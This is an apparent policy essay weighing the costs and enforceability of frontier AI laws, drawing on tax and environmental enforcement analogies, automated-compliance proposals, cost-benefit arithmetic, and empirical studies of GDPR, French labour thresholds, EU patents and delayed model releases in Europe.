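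Fingerprinting is a less encouraging case. Federal researchers began work on automated matching in 1967. Officials badly wanted the technology for airports after the attacks of September 2001, but the United States did not begin taking ten fingerprints at all its airports and visa offices until 2008. If a good test of dangerous capability will take that long, a law that demands one now will produce confident audit reports based on little evidence. Guha and colleagues warn about this kind of false assurance.

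Still, waiting won't produce the tools for enforcement, because chipmakers have little reason to start developing chips that count their own operations unless a government asks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely.

The lack of a reliable test for dangerous models matters more for some legal duties than for others. Developers can report incidents and give government testers access to their models without such a test, and both would help researchers create one. But an agency can't sensibly grant or refuse licenses without it, so its absence is a good reason to postpone licensing but not reporting.

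### Laws that work without catching everyone

Tax agencies collect most of what people owe without auditing most taxpayers. In the United States, employers report wages to the tax agency, which compares them with what workers declare. Taxpayers sign their returns under penalty of perjury, and the agency pays informants. Environmental law uses similar methods. Factories that discharge waste into rivers test the water themselves and send in signed reports, and knowingly filing a false one is a crime.

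A fine deters a firm from breaking these laws, roughly, when the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds what the firm saves by cheating. The fine has to be about 1.7 times the saving if that chance is 59%, and ten times if it is 10%. At 59%, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation has an expected cost of $590,000. A large frontier developer could probably save more than that by skipping tests, though it would also be risking its reputation.

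Company audits are an even closer comparison. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of auditors. For 2022 the board expected to report deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected, but Guha and colleagues cite research finding that its inspections have improved audit quality, in the United States and abroad. They also note that securities law doesn't depend on regulators alone, because shareholders can sue over false statements. A law can evidently work even if regulators don't catch every violation. The clinical trial rules had a different weakness, since officials knew about the violations and did nothing.

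No instrument measures how dangerous a model is, whereas tax officials can count dollars and environmental officials can measure chemicals. A defender of the enforcement argument can point to this difference, but it makes enforcement in those fields look easier than it is. Environmental law aims to prevent illness, which officials can seldom trace to one factory, so legislators limited emissions or required particular equipment because inspectors could check those. Laws on frontier models can also regulate what inspectors can check, and the state laws largely do. Regulators can usually determine from company records, signed statements and whistleblowers whether a developer followed its safety framework and reported incidents on time.

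Under this solution, a developer can satisfy the measurable rule and still release something dangerous. Baker and colleagues point out that even if treaty inspectors can prove that a model scored below some level on a risk test, someone has to show separately that the test addresses the danger. Scientists have decades of data connecting pollution with disease, but no comparable record connecting test scores or safety frameworks with AI catastrophes.

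The borrowed methods also reveal only what a company already knows. An employee can report that managers hid a bad test result, but not a danger that nobody at the company has discovered. Liability gives developers a reason to look for unknown dangers, because they may have to pay for the harm that results. But courts award damages after the harm has happened, and a company can't pay more than it has.

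A tax agency can also tolerate missing many cases because each one is small, whereas a single missed violation by a frontier developer could kill people. But there are few enough frontier developers that a regulator could watch each one closely, which no tax agency could do with taxpayers. Ansari suggests holding monitoring hardware to the standard nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering may be possible but always leaves evidence. This would suit a training run that lasts months, since officials would have time to step in. It would help much less with the release of an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

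## The case that rules can be both affordable and checkable

Supporters of frontier laws can accept much of both arguments. If every AI company needed a license tomorrow, the cost would be high and regulators could not yet enforce the law well. But legislators choose which companies a law covers, which duties come first and when heavier ones begin. Supporters argue that making these choices well can keep a law affordable for developers and simple enough for inspectors to enforce.

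### Few companies, and the lightest duties first

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose what they know about their models and outsiders check it. It also recommends making duties proportionate to the risk a company poses, so that the company can afford to comply. American law already scales duties this way in other fields. For instance, the Federal Reserve applies extra scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

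Training compute is a rough guide to what a developer can afford. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) notes that 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $100 million when researchers proposed that threshold in 2023. Smaller companies will eventually reach the threshold as computing gets cheaper, so SB 1047 also set a minimum training cost in dollars. A law that covers only developers above such thresholds leaves most of the industry alone and gives inspectors few companies to watch, but it does nothing about a dangerous model from a smaller company, as Newsom objected in 2024.

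Bommasani and colleagues present their measures as a package, without a timetable, but their reasoning favors starting with disclosure and incident reports. Companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, so publishing it costs them little, but they currently publish little of it. In a 2024 index, 14 large developers averaged 47% for openness about their models' risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that developers could disclose much more before they had to sacrifice security, trade secrets or speed.

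Incident reporting costs developers little because they have to report only when something goes wrong. Bommasani and colleagues call it a "critical first step" toward using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation. They advise agencies to begin with a short list of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have buried important reports among trivial ones. Agencies would then widen the list as they learned from the reports. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

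A mandatory reporting system still needs staff to read the reports and pursue companies that don't file them. Reporting can be low even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines. The federal cybersecurity agency's mandatory incident-reporting system is estimated to cost several billion dollars over ten years, though a system for a handful of AI developers would presumably cost far less.

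The states have followed roughly this order. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that seeks to carry out the report's recommendations. Illinois then added an audit requirement that starts in 2028, when auditors will have two years of California's published frameworks to learn from.

If legislators wait to learn from incidents, the first serious one could be the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want them to consider simulations and adversarial tests as well as past harms, arguing that "we do not need to observe a nuclear weapon explode" to know that it would do great damage. But physicists can predict a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory, and Bommasani and colleagues say that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. Legislators who plan to add duties in stages may have to decide on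 the heavier ones before the evidence is clear, and investors will start worrying about those duties as soon as anyone announces them.

### Can regulation help the companies it regulates?

Some supporters go further and say that good rules increase innovation. Michael Porter, a Harvard economist, argued in the 1990s that environmental rules push firms to redesign their products and processes, and that the new designs can earn more than the rules cost. Economists distinguish a weak and a strong version of this Porter hypothesis. In the weak version, regulation leads firms to invent things that help them comply, such as a cleaner engine, but the firms may still lose money overall. In the strong version, the inventions earn firms more than they spend on complying.

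The weak version probably holds for frontier AI, since a law that requires audits creates customers for better testing tools. The strong version is harder to believe, because if a safer design were more profitable, developers should adopt it without a law. Perhaps the best answer is that developers share a reputation. One careless company can make people distrust all AI, and a careful company cannot prevent this alone, so a rule that binds every developer might leave them all better off. This argument shows only how the strong version could be true.

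Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, uses the Porter hypothesis in a broader argument that regulation is not the main reason Europe has so few large technology companies. Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, points out that Europe regulated its digital economy only lightly before 2010. Google (founded in 1998) and Facebook (2004) had no European equals even then. Bradford blames four other causes:

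- Languages and national laws divide the European market, so companies struggle to grow across it.
- Capital markets are too shallow to finance fast-growing companies.
- Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage people from taking risks.
- Immigration policy does too little to attract foreign talent.

The dates are strong evidence that regulation didn't cause the original gap. They don't show that later rules were harmless, and Bradford accepts that Europe's data protection law imposed real costs, especially on small technology companies. In 2024 Bradford thought it was too early to judge the effect of AI rules.

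According to an article in Lawfare, European officials became less confident that regulation brings growth after Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported that Europe had failed to build an innovative technology economy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening its digital rules. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* doubts that this will help much, because foreign companies dominate the market and might gain as much as European ones from looser rules.

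Supporters also say that rules build trust. Bradford's best example is Apple, which in 2021 began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Meta's share price fell 26% in February 2022 after it disclosed that the change would cost it billions of dollars a year, while Apple's own advertising revenue rose sharply. Apple clearly profited from stricter privacy, but it made the change largely as a business strategy. The episode shows that protecting customers can be profitable, but it is weaker evidence on whether a law would make it profitable.

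*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case using aviation. In 1959, a passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. The chance in the United States and Europe is now about 1 in 29 million, and the paper attributes the improvement to increasingly strict rules. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts must also have helped, but strict regulation evidently did not stop aviation from growing. The paper's broader claim, that regulation is the foundation of innovation, is weaker because it defines innovation as *responsible* innovation. By that definition, a useful product that a rule delays or blocks may not count as a loss.

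Both sides accept clarity as a benefit of regulation. The Commission defended the AI Act partly by arguing that without it, each member state would have a different AI law. Thierer and Londono use nearly the same reasoning when they ask Congress for one national standard, though they want a lighter one.

### Letting AI do the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI will make AI laws cheaper to comply with by doing much of the work, which they call automated compliance. They say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, and Frazier also wrote against state AI laws with Thierer. Technology has lowered the cost of a rule before. The Obama administration's Clean Power Plan turned out to cost much less than officials had estimated, largely because renewable energy became cheaper.

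They expect AI agents to handle many of the tasks that people now do at a computer. An agent could attack a new model to find its weaknesses, run safety evaluations, help explain the model's internal workings and guard its weights against hackers. Agents could also follow changes in the law, turn them into company procedures, write transparency reports, train employees and answer regulators' questions.

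Some costs would remain even if compliance were automated. A data center would still need physical security, and some tests need people to probe the model. If a law bars a developer from distributing a model's weights for six months, software can't shorten the wait, so automation is a much better answer to complaints about paperwork than to complaints about delay. The average American firm spends only 1.34% of its labor costs on regulatory tasks, by one estimate that O'Keefe and Frazier cite, so even complete automation would save such a firm no more than that. Frontier developers may have more to save because expert testing is expensive.

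There is also a problem of timing, because a law passed today imposes today's costs. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain models without authorization. It would cover models that took more than $10 million of compute to train and that raised an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50%, or halved the cost. The law would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed that

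- could tell whether a model was covered, wrongly flagging no more than 1% of harmless models and missing no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- was available to every covered firm on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model; and
- produced a summary that people could easily review.

A trigger limits compliance costs for every firm the law covers, while an exemption spares only small firms and leaves large ones to pay whatever compliance costs. With a trigger, software companies also know that they will have customers if they build the test.

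O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the danger that a model able to help make a pathogen could be developed before the test is, so the law would not yet be in force when people most need it. Setting a deadline for the law to take effect would limit the delay, but developers might then have to comply without the cheap test.

The accuracy requirement would also be very hard to meet. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to try it on about 300 of them without a miss (0.99^300 is about 5%). CSIS counted only three models of any kind above the American compute threshold in May 2026. Researchers could make hundreds of variants of one dangerous model, but a test that catches them all might still miss a model built differently. The Secretary would probably have to choose between never letting the law take effect and certifying the test on thin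 evidence.

The European Union recently considered a similar trigger for the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses. The Commission wanted these duties to begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that technical standards or guidelines were ready, or on a final deadline if that came first, according to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a note by the law firm CMS. Members of the European Parliament rejected this in March 2026 as too uncertain, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*, and the eventual agreement set fixed dates instead. A trigger can therefore lower compliance costs while making the rules less predictable.

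O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding companies that use an approved compliance tool. Regulators might inspect them less often, or courts might presume that they had obeyed the law. These rewards would make the tool's mistakes more serious. A company could give it incomplete information or learn how to fool it. And if the tool and the model it checks were trained on similar data, they may miss the same problems, and the tool would then add much less protection than an independent check.

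O'Keefe and Frazier point out that an attacker could use a tool that recognizes pathogen-building ability to train a model to have that ability. Regulators could reduce some of the risks of automated testing by restricting access to the tool, keeping some test cases secret and having people recheck a random sample of results. Each precaution would add back some of the cost that automation removed.

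### Comparing a rule's cost with the harm it prevents

Whether a rule is affordable depends on what it achieves. By the usual cost-benefit test, a rule is worth its cost *C* if

Δp × H > C

where Δp is the fall in the probability of some harm and H is the size of that harm in money. Suppose a rule costs developers and users $2 billion a year, and that the harm is an attack that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, H is $1 trillion. The rule then has to lower the yearly probability of the attack by more than 0.2 percentage points ($2 billion ÷ $1 trillion).

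If the probability of such an attack would otherwise be 1% a year and the rule prevents a quarter of them, the probability falls by 0.25 percentage points and the rule passes. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results.

| Assumption | Fall in yearly probability | Harm | Expected benefit per year | Cost per year | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.25 points | $1 trillion | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
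| The attack is ten times less likely | 0.025 points | $1 trillion | $250 million | $2 billion | No |
| Developers evade the rule in half the cases that matter | 0.125 points | $1 trillion | $1.25 billion | $2 billion | No |
| The attack would kill a million people | 0.25 points | $10 trillion | $25 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| The rule also delays releases, costing users $50 billion | 0.25 points | $1 trillion | $2.5 billion | $52 billion | No |

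People disagree about all of these inputs. Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts think the most serious risks are decades away, while others think society-wide harm could come within months. They also advise legislators to count only the *marginal* risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. That can make Δp much smaller. Evasion also lowers Δp, so a rule that regulators can't enforce may fail the test even if the danger is real and the cost is modest.

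The test tends to favor light requirements. In the starting example, a disclosure rule that cost $20 million a year would pass if it prevented one attack in 50,000 years. But it would fail if nobody read the reports, because then it wouldn't prevent any attacks.

The arithmetic is much less helpful for supporters who worry about human extinction. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so even the $52 billion rule would justify its cost if it lowered the yearly probability of extinction by one in a million. Nobody can measure a change that small, or show that the rule doesn't slightly raise the risk by helping a less careful developer take the lead. Supporters who rely on such a large H need a convincing account of how the rule makes catastrophe less likely.

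### When slowing down is the purpose

Some supporters of regulation want it to slow AI down. O'Keefe and Frazier describe views ranging from deregulation to "pausing" AI progress, and cite a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a pause. Supporters of a slowdown think it would give researchers time to make models safer and regulators time to develop tests. They can accept that patients would wait longer for new medicines and still think the extra time is worth more. In the cost-benefit test, they expect the delay itself to increase Δp.

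If patent counts or release dates showed that a law had slowed developers, Thierer would take that as a reason to repeal it, but a supporter of a pause would conclude that it was working. Such evidence can't settle their disagreement, which is about whether slower progress is good.

Opponents answer that a country that slows down alone may lose its lead to China or another rival without making anyone safer. A pause by all the leading countries would avoid this problem, but inspectors do not yet have reliable hardware for catching a country that cheats. Opponents can also fairly object if someone promotes a law as cheap while hoping it will be a serious obstacle.

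People who want cheap rules and people who want a pause can support the same disclosure law, but they will disagree about what should follow. An automatability trigger lets AI progress continue until compliance is cheap, which is the opposite of what supporters of a pause want. Those supporters also have to explain who would use the time to build better tests or safer models. If nobody does, the same dangerous model comes out after a six-month delay.

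## Does regulation reduce innovation? Evidence from data protection, labour and patent studies

Developers of frontier models have had binding duties only since August 2025, so most evidence on whether strict rules slow innovation comes from older laws. Economists have most closely studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became law in 2016 and took effect in May 2018. Under the GDPR, an organization needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. It must state its purpose in advance and keep records of its compliance. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

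Most studies of the GDPR use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes in a group affected by the law with changes in a group that isn't. If investment grew by 10% in Europe after the law and by 30% in the United States, the estimated effect is a loss of 20 percentage points of growth. This assumes that investment in Europe would otherwise have grown as fast as in the United States. It also requires an unaffected group, which is hard to find because the GDPR covers any company in the world that handles Europeans' data.

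### The missing apps

The best-known estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared had few users, with a combined market share of about 3%.

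The apps that developers never launched probably mattered more. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers evidently couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, so whatever discouraged them kept good apps as well as bad ones off the market. Janßen and colleagues use a model of demand to estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps.

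Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and it later removed those that developers hadn't updated. It also removed apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number of apps in its store did not drop in the same way.

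Janßen and colleagues note that the apps that disappeared were more likely to request sensitive permissions and had fewer updates, which they take as a sign of the GDPR's effect. But Google was purging the same kinds of apps. Comparing countries doesn't separate the GDPR's effect from Google's purge either, because 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared in the year after the law took effect, as did 38% to 50% of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU.

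The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss because, by Janßen and colleagues' count, it was just as steep in Apple's store. Their survey of 650 German developers also suggests a real effect, though perhaps a smaller one. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app but decided not to launch it. The researchers could not survey developers who had already given up.

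### Venture capital and profits

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world. After the regulation took effect in May 2018, European companies closed fewer deals and raised less money relative to companies elsewhere. New companies and those that relied on data did worst. According to a press release from DCI, a research institute, the relative fall was 26% in the number of monthly deals and 34% in the average amount raised. The institute has an interest in the subject, and Wagman acknowledged its support in the 2018 working paper. The data also end within a year of the regulation taking effect.

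These are losses relative to other regions. *Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026), a research review, reports that venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021. The comparison could also exaggerate the loss. If Europe and the United States each had 100 deals and investors moved ten from Europe to the United States, Europe would have 90 and the United States 110. The gap would be 20, twice what Europe lost. This is plausible because American investors account for much of the decline. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans also became less likely to lead investor groups in European companies. This matters because lead investors often provide advice and contacts as well as money.

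Companies with heavy exposure to EU markets also lost an average of 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales after the GDPR took effect, according to a study of 61 countries cited in the Brookings commentary *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026). Small technology companies lost more, while big IT service providers had no significant decline. Lower profits leave a company with less to spend on research, but they don't show that it invented less.

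### Fewer products that are new to the market

Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, measured innovation more directly, using a German survey covering 2011 to 2020 in which companies reported how much of their sales came from new products. They compared companies whose managers said data protection rules had affected their innovation with similar companies whose managers said the rules had not.

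Total innovation did not change significantly, but companies moved from radical innovation (products new to the market) to incremental innovation (products new only to the company). The share of sales from radical products fell by 0.9 percentage points, and the share from incremental ones rose by 1.8 points. Small and young companies accounted for most of the change.

Blind and colleagues think the law made companies reorganize their data, which helped them improve existing products but left less time and money for inventing new ones. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that companies altered products to comply with the law and then counted the alterations as innovations, which would explain part of the rise in incremental innovation. The managers' answers also weaken the evidence, because a manager whose new product had failed might well have blamed the GDPR.

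Other surveys ask companies directly whether the law has held them back. Bitkom, a German digital industry association, has found every year since 2020 that at least 56% of companies had a project fail, or didn't attempt one, because of the GDPR, up from 14% in 2019. The economic research institute ZEW got milder answers in 2019, when 35% of companies said the law had complicated innovation, 40% saw no effect and fewer than 5% said it had helped. A company with twenty projects can answer yes to Bitkom's question after losing only one. Bitkom also wants the law changed, and Bitkom (2026) calls for a reform that would give companies more legal certainty and better conditions for using data.

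Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find that the GDPR had a modest effect at most, and their working title was "Much Ado about Little?" They instead concluded that the law has significantly harmed European innovation, even though they distrust several of the prominent studies, including the one on apps and another on clinical trials that did not control for Covid. Their case depends on the agreement of many imperfect studies and anecdotes, which is a decent reason to believe that the harm is real but doesn't establish how large it is.

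### French firms with 49 employees

French labor law allows a cleaner test because several duties begin abruptly when a firm reaches 50 employees. It must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, and appoint a union representative. A firm with 49 employees has none of these duties but is otherwise much like one with 50, so a sudden change in innovation at that threshold would probably be caused by the law.

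*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied about 182,000 French firms that started with between 10 and 100 employees, using records from 1994 to 2007. The share of firms with a patent rises almost in a straight line with size, but it drops just below 50 employees, the point at which many French labour regulations begin to apply. Successful inventions make firms grow, so firms just below the threshold have less reason to innovate if they want to avoid those regulations.

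The drop could also arise because unambitious firms, which would not have invented much anyway, gather below the threshold. To test this, Aghion and colleagues looked at what firms did when foreign demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than others, which suggests that they were holding back on innovation.

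Estimating the loss to the whole country takes a model. Above the line, the number of patents rises with firm size about 5% more slowly than it does below. In the model, the ratio of the two slopes is

(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)) = 0.949

where τ is the cost of the law, expressed as a tax on profits, and η describes how quickly innovation becomes more expensive as a firm does more of it. Earlier research suggests that η is about 1.5. The exponent is then 2, and τ comes out at about 2.6%. A tax of that size lowers innovation in the model by 5.7% and cuts France's yearly growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%.

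The estimated loss of 5.7% is much less certain than the drop below 50 employees. The loss is 9.2% if η is 1.3 and 2.9% if η is 2. Uncertainty about the two slopes matters even more. When Aghion and colleagues redrew the slopes 100,000 times within their margins of error, the middle half of the estimated losses ran from about 1% to 10.5%.

The French rules deterred only incremental inventions. Patents in the top 10% by later citations barely dropped near the threshold, presumably because a firm will accept the extra duties for a big success but not for a small one. Blind and colleagues found the opposite for the GDPR. The French rules penalize growth past a certain point, while the GDPR uses up staff time and restricts data that a company might need for something new. A frontier law could have either effect. Its $500 million revenue threshold might discourage a company just below it from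 growing, and its audits would take up researchers' time at the companies above it.

### Patents after three European laws

The main evidence on the other side is a London School of Economics discussion paper, *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026). It uses data on 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare patenting before and after the GDPR, the European Green Deal (a package of climate measures announced in 2019) and the AI Act. EU applications in the relevant technologies did not fall after any of the three.

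| Law and technology | EU growth, all patents | US growth, all patents | EU growth, international patents | US growth, international patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: privacy technology | 22.6% | 47.4% | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| Green Deal: green technology | 20.2% | 3.2% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| AI Act: core AI | 97.9% | 78.6% | 126.7% | 104.9% |

In a fast-growing field like AI, a law could halve the growth of patents and the total would still rise, so a comparison with the United States is more informative than checking for an absolute decline. The EU did considerably worse than the United States on privacy technology after the GDPR. Tomić and Dragičević reverse this result by counting only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, which they treat as higher quality. But this filter may measure international teamwork more than quality, because it includes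 a patent by three colleagues from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands but excludes one by three colleagues from California, Texas and New York.

The privacy patents also cover computer security and cryptography, which companies need in order to comply with the GDPR. More inventions in those fields would fit the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, but they show little about the advertising or health products the law might have prevented. The Green Deal and the AI Act came with large public investments, and Tomić and Dragičević say they can't separate the effects of the money from those of the rules. They consider the GDPR their cleanest test of regulation alone.

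The study also used synthetic control. No single country is a good match for the EU, so this method blends several countries into an imitation EU that behaved like the real one before the law. For privacy technology, the best blend was 70% United States and 30% Japan. Any gap between the real EU and the imitation after 2018 is the estimated effect of the GDPR. The share of patents in privacy technology ended up 4.6 percentage points lower in the real EU than in the imitation.

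To check whether this could be chance, Tomić and Dragičević repeated the exercise for 11 other countries, pretending that each had passed the GDPR in 2018. The EU's result was the third most negative of the 12, so a result at least this negative would appear about a quarter of the time without any law. Even if the EU's result had been the most negative, the probability would have been one in 12, or about 8%. Economists usually want 5% or less, so this test could not have shown that the GDPR was harmful.

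Tomić and Dragičević's test of the AI Act has a more basic problem, because it dates the Act to April 2021, when the European Commission proposed it, and includes only one year of patents after that. At most, their result shows that proposing the Act didn't immediately put inventors off. Patent offices normally keep applications secret for 18 months, so applications filed after the Act's duties on frontier models began in August 2025 will start to appear only in early 2027.

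Even then, patents will be a poor measure of progress in frontier AI. Developers keep many of their training methods secret and publish others in papers. A patent count also gives a minor improvement the same weight as a breakthrough. If a law delayed every new model by six months, the count might not change, because companies can file patents long before they release a product.

Other measures are also flawed. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen point out that research spending may include compliance costs, so a burdensome law could make a company look more innovative. Surveys depend on honest answers and often have low response rates. Studies of start-ups tend to miss those that failed early. Still, Tomić and Dragičević report that European companies' research spending on digital services stayed between 15% and 18% of the American level from 2010 to 2022, with no visible change in 2018,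 when the GDPR took effect. This counts against the law having had a large effect.

People who oppose deregulation will probably quote another result from Tomić and Dragičević, that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of the economy. Using data from 33 countries over 19 years, they attribute 51% of the gap to divided capital markets, 48% to the mix of industries, 34% to public research spending and 1.7% to regulation. The margin of error for regulation runs from −4% to 9.7%. With two smaller factors, the shares add up to about 155% because the factors overlap.

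This supports Bradford's argument that Europe lags mainly for other reasons, but it doesn't mean that the GDPR or the AI Act has only a 2% effect. The analysis measures regulation with an index of product market rules, which covers things like business licenses and state ownership and was not designed to measure data protection or AI law. The total being explained also includes public research spending, so that spending was almost bound to look important.

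### Clearer rules or fewer rules?

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen consider the evidence on regulation mixed, but find much more agreement that *uncertainty* about regulation discourages investment. In the United States, for example, the first medical device of a new kind takes about a third longer to win approval than later ones, and the delay shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance. Some of their other evidence, such as a study of uncertainty about monetary policy, is less relevant.

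An example shows why uncertainty makes companies wait. Suppose a product costs $100 million to develop. It will earn $130 million if a coming rule is lenient and $80 million if the rule is strict, and the two are equally likely. A company that invests now gains $5 million on average. If it waits to see the rule and invests only if the rule is lenient, it gains $15 million on average, minus the cost of the delay. It should therefore wait unless the delay costs more than $10 million.

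If legislators instead announced a moderate rule, under which the product would earn $105 million, the company would invest immediately, but if they announced the strict rule, it would never invest. Clarity helps only when companies can afford to follow the rule. The evidence on uncertainty is therefore a good reason to prefer a clear rule to an equally strict but vague one, but it doesn't show that strict rules are harmless.

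Having no rules would still leave companies guessing what legislators might do next. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen warn that President Trump's executive order against state AI laws could itself create uncertainty that harms innovation. A developer in California, for example, now has to follow the state's law without knowing whether it will remain in force.

The GDPR shows how hard it is to separate a rule's strictness from its vagueness. It sets broad principles so that it can apply to new technologies, and about 80% of German companies call legal uncertainty a key challenge. Martin and von Grafenstein think vague duties combined with huge fines often paralyze people. At one European public institution, economists collecting prices from websites had to accept worse data to avoid accidentally collecting personal information from product reviews. The law firm Clifford Chance says national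 authorities interpret the GDPR differently.

The GDPR lets companies reduce this uncertainty through approved codes of conduct and certification, but Martin and von Grafenstein say that regulators made the procedures so complex that hardly anyone uses them. Some of the harm that economists attribute to the GDPR might therefore have been avoidable without weakening anyone's rights, though no study has yet measured how much.

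### What carries over to frontier developers

The GDPR seems to have hurt small companies most, and the main duties in the American frontier laws don't apply to small companies. Frontier developers are more like the big IT providers that had no significant loss of profit, or the 11 large American financial companies in a study that Martin and von Grafenstein review. The financial companies with more European business invested more in AI, perhaps because the GDPR had forced them to organise their data. Eleven companies are far too few to prove this, but the result fits the idea that rich companies can cope with a demanding law.

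These findings are somewhat reassuring about reporting and audit duties, which mostly take up staff time. They are much weaker evidence about licensing, because neither the GDPR nor the French labor rules make a company wait for approval before it releases a product. The nearest comparison is medical devices, where approval takes longer for new kinds of product. The studies also average over hundreds or thousands of companies, while only a handful train frontier models. If a law badly slowed one of that handful, the whole field might suffer, yet economists would struggle to distinguish the law's effect from an ordinary failed training run.

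With more models, economists could use the French method to check whether developers keep training runs just below 10^26 FLOP, as French firms stay just below 50 employees. So few models are above that threshold that any pattern could easily be chance. The EU's lower threshold covers more models, so it is a little more promising. Comparing developers before and after a law also won't work well, because a law can apply to all the large developers at once, as Illinois's audits will.

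If a law required an audit of every major model, the regulator could choose at random whether each audit took place before or after release. Economists could then fairly compare how long the two groups of models took to get from the end of training to release. If that time normally has a standard deviation of two months, a study with 12 models in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an average delay of about 2.3 months. It would almost certainly detect a six-month delay but would probably miss a two-week delay. Developers would have to tell the regulator when they finished training each model, which would take them almost no effort.

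## Have AI rules delayed models or raised developers' costs?

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the British research organization GovAI, examines whether frontier models reached users late, which studies of apps, investment and patents can't show. GovAI collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Its researchers checked whether each model was released in the EU and the UK later than in the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

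The EU got 11% of the releases late or not at all, and the UK 7%. That makes 68 cases, about 42 in the EU and 26 in the UK, so a model that was late in both seems to count twice. The researchers attribute 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Even if all 12 cases they don't attribute mainly to regulation were in the EU, regulation would be the main cause of about 30 EU cases, or 8% of all releases.

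Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model at the time. UK users never had to wait for the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by overall ability. EU users waited 71 days for the web app of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked first, but developers there could build on it from the day of the American release. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

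### Privacy law and the AI Act

GovAI identifies data protection law as the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies train models on personal data. Companies seem to have had more trouble with models that handle images, audio or live video than with text models. In 2024, for example, Meta decided not to release the multimodal version of its Llama model in the EU, blaming "unpredictable" regulation. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, Meta still planned to release the model in the UK, which has similar data protection laws.

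If similar laws produced more delays in the EU than in the UK, the wording of the law can't be the whole explanation. GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. This fits the evidence that vagueness accounts for some of the GDPR's harm. Delays also became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model. Regulators had clarified the rules by then, but the companies had also become more commercial and built up their compliance departments. The study can't separate the effects of these changes.

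The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed launches in Europe. Launches were delayed, but this finding gives little support to Levine's claim that the Act was already discouraging them. News coverage such as Figueiredo (2026), *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, attributed the delays to the GDPR instead. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end, so it is too early to conclude that the Act will cause no delays.

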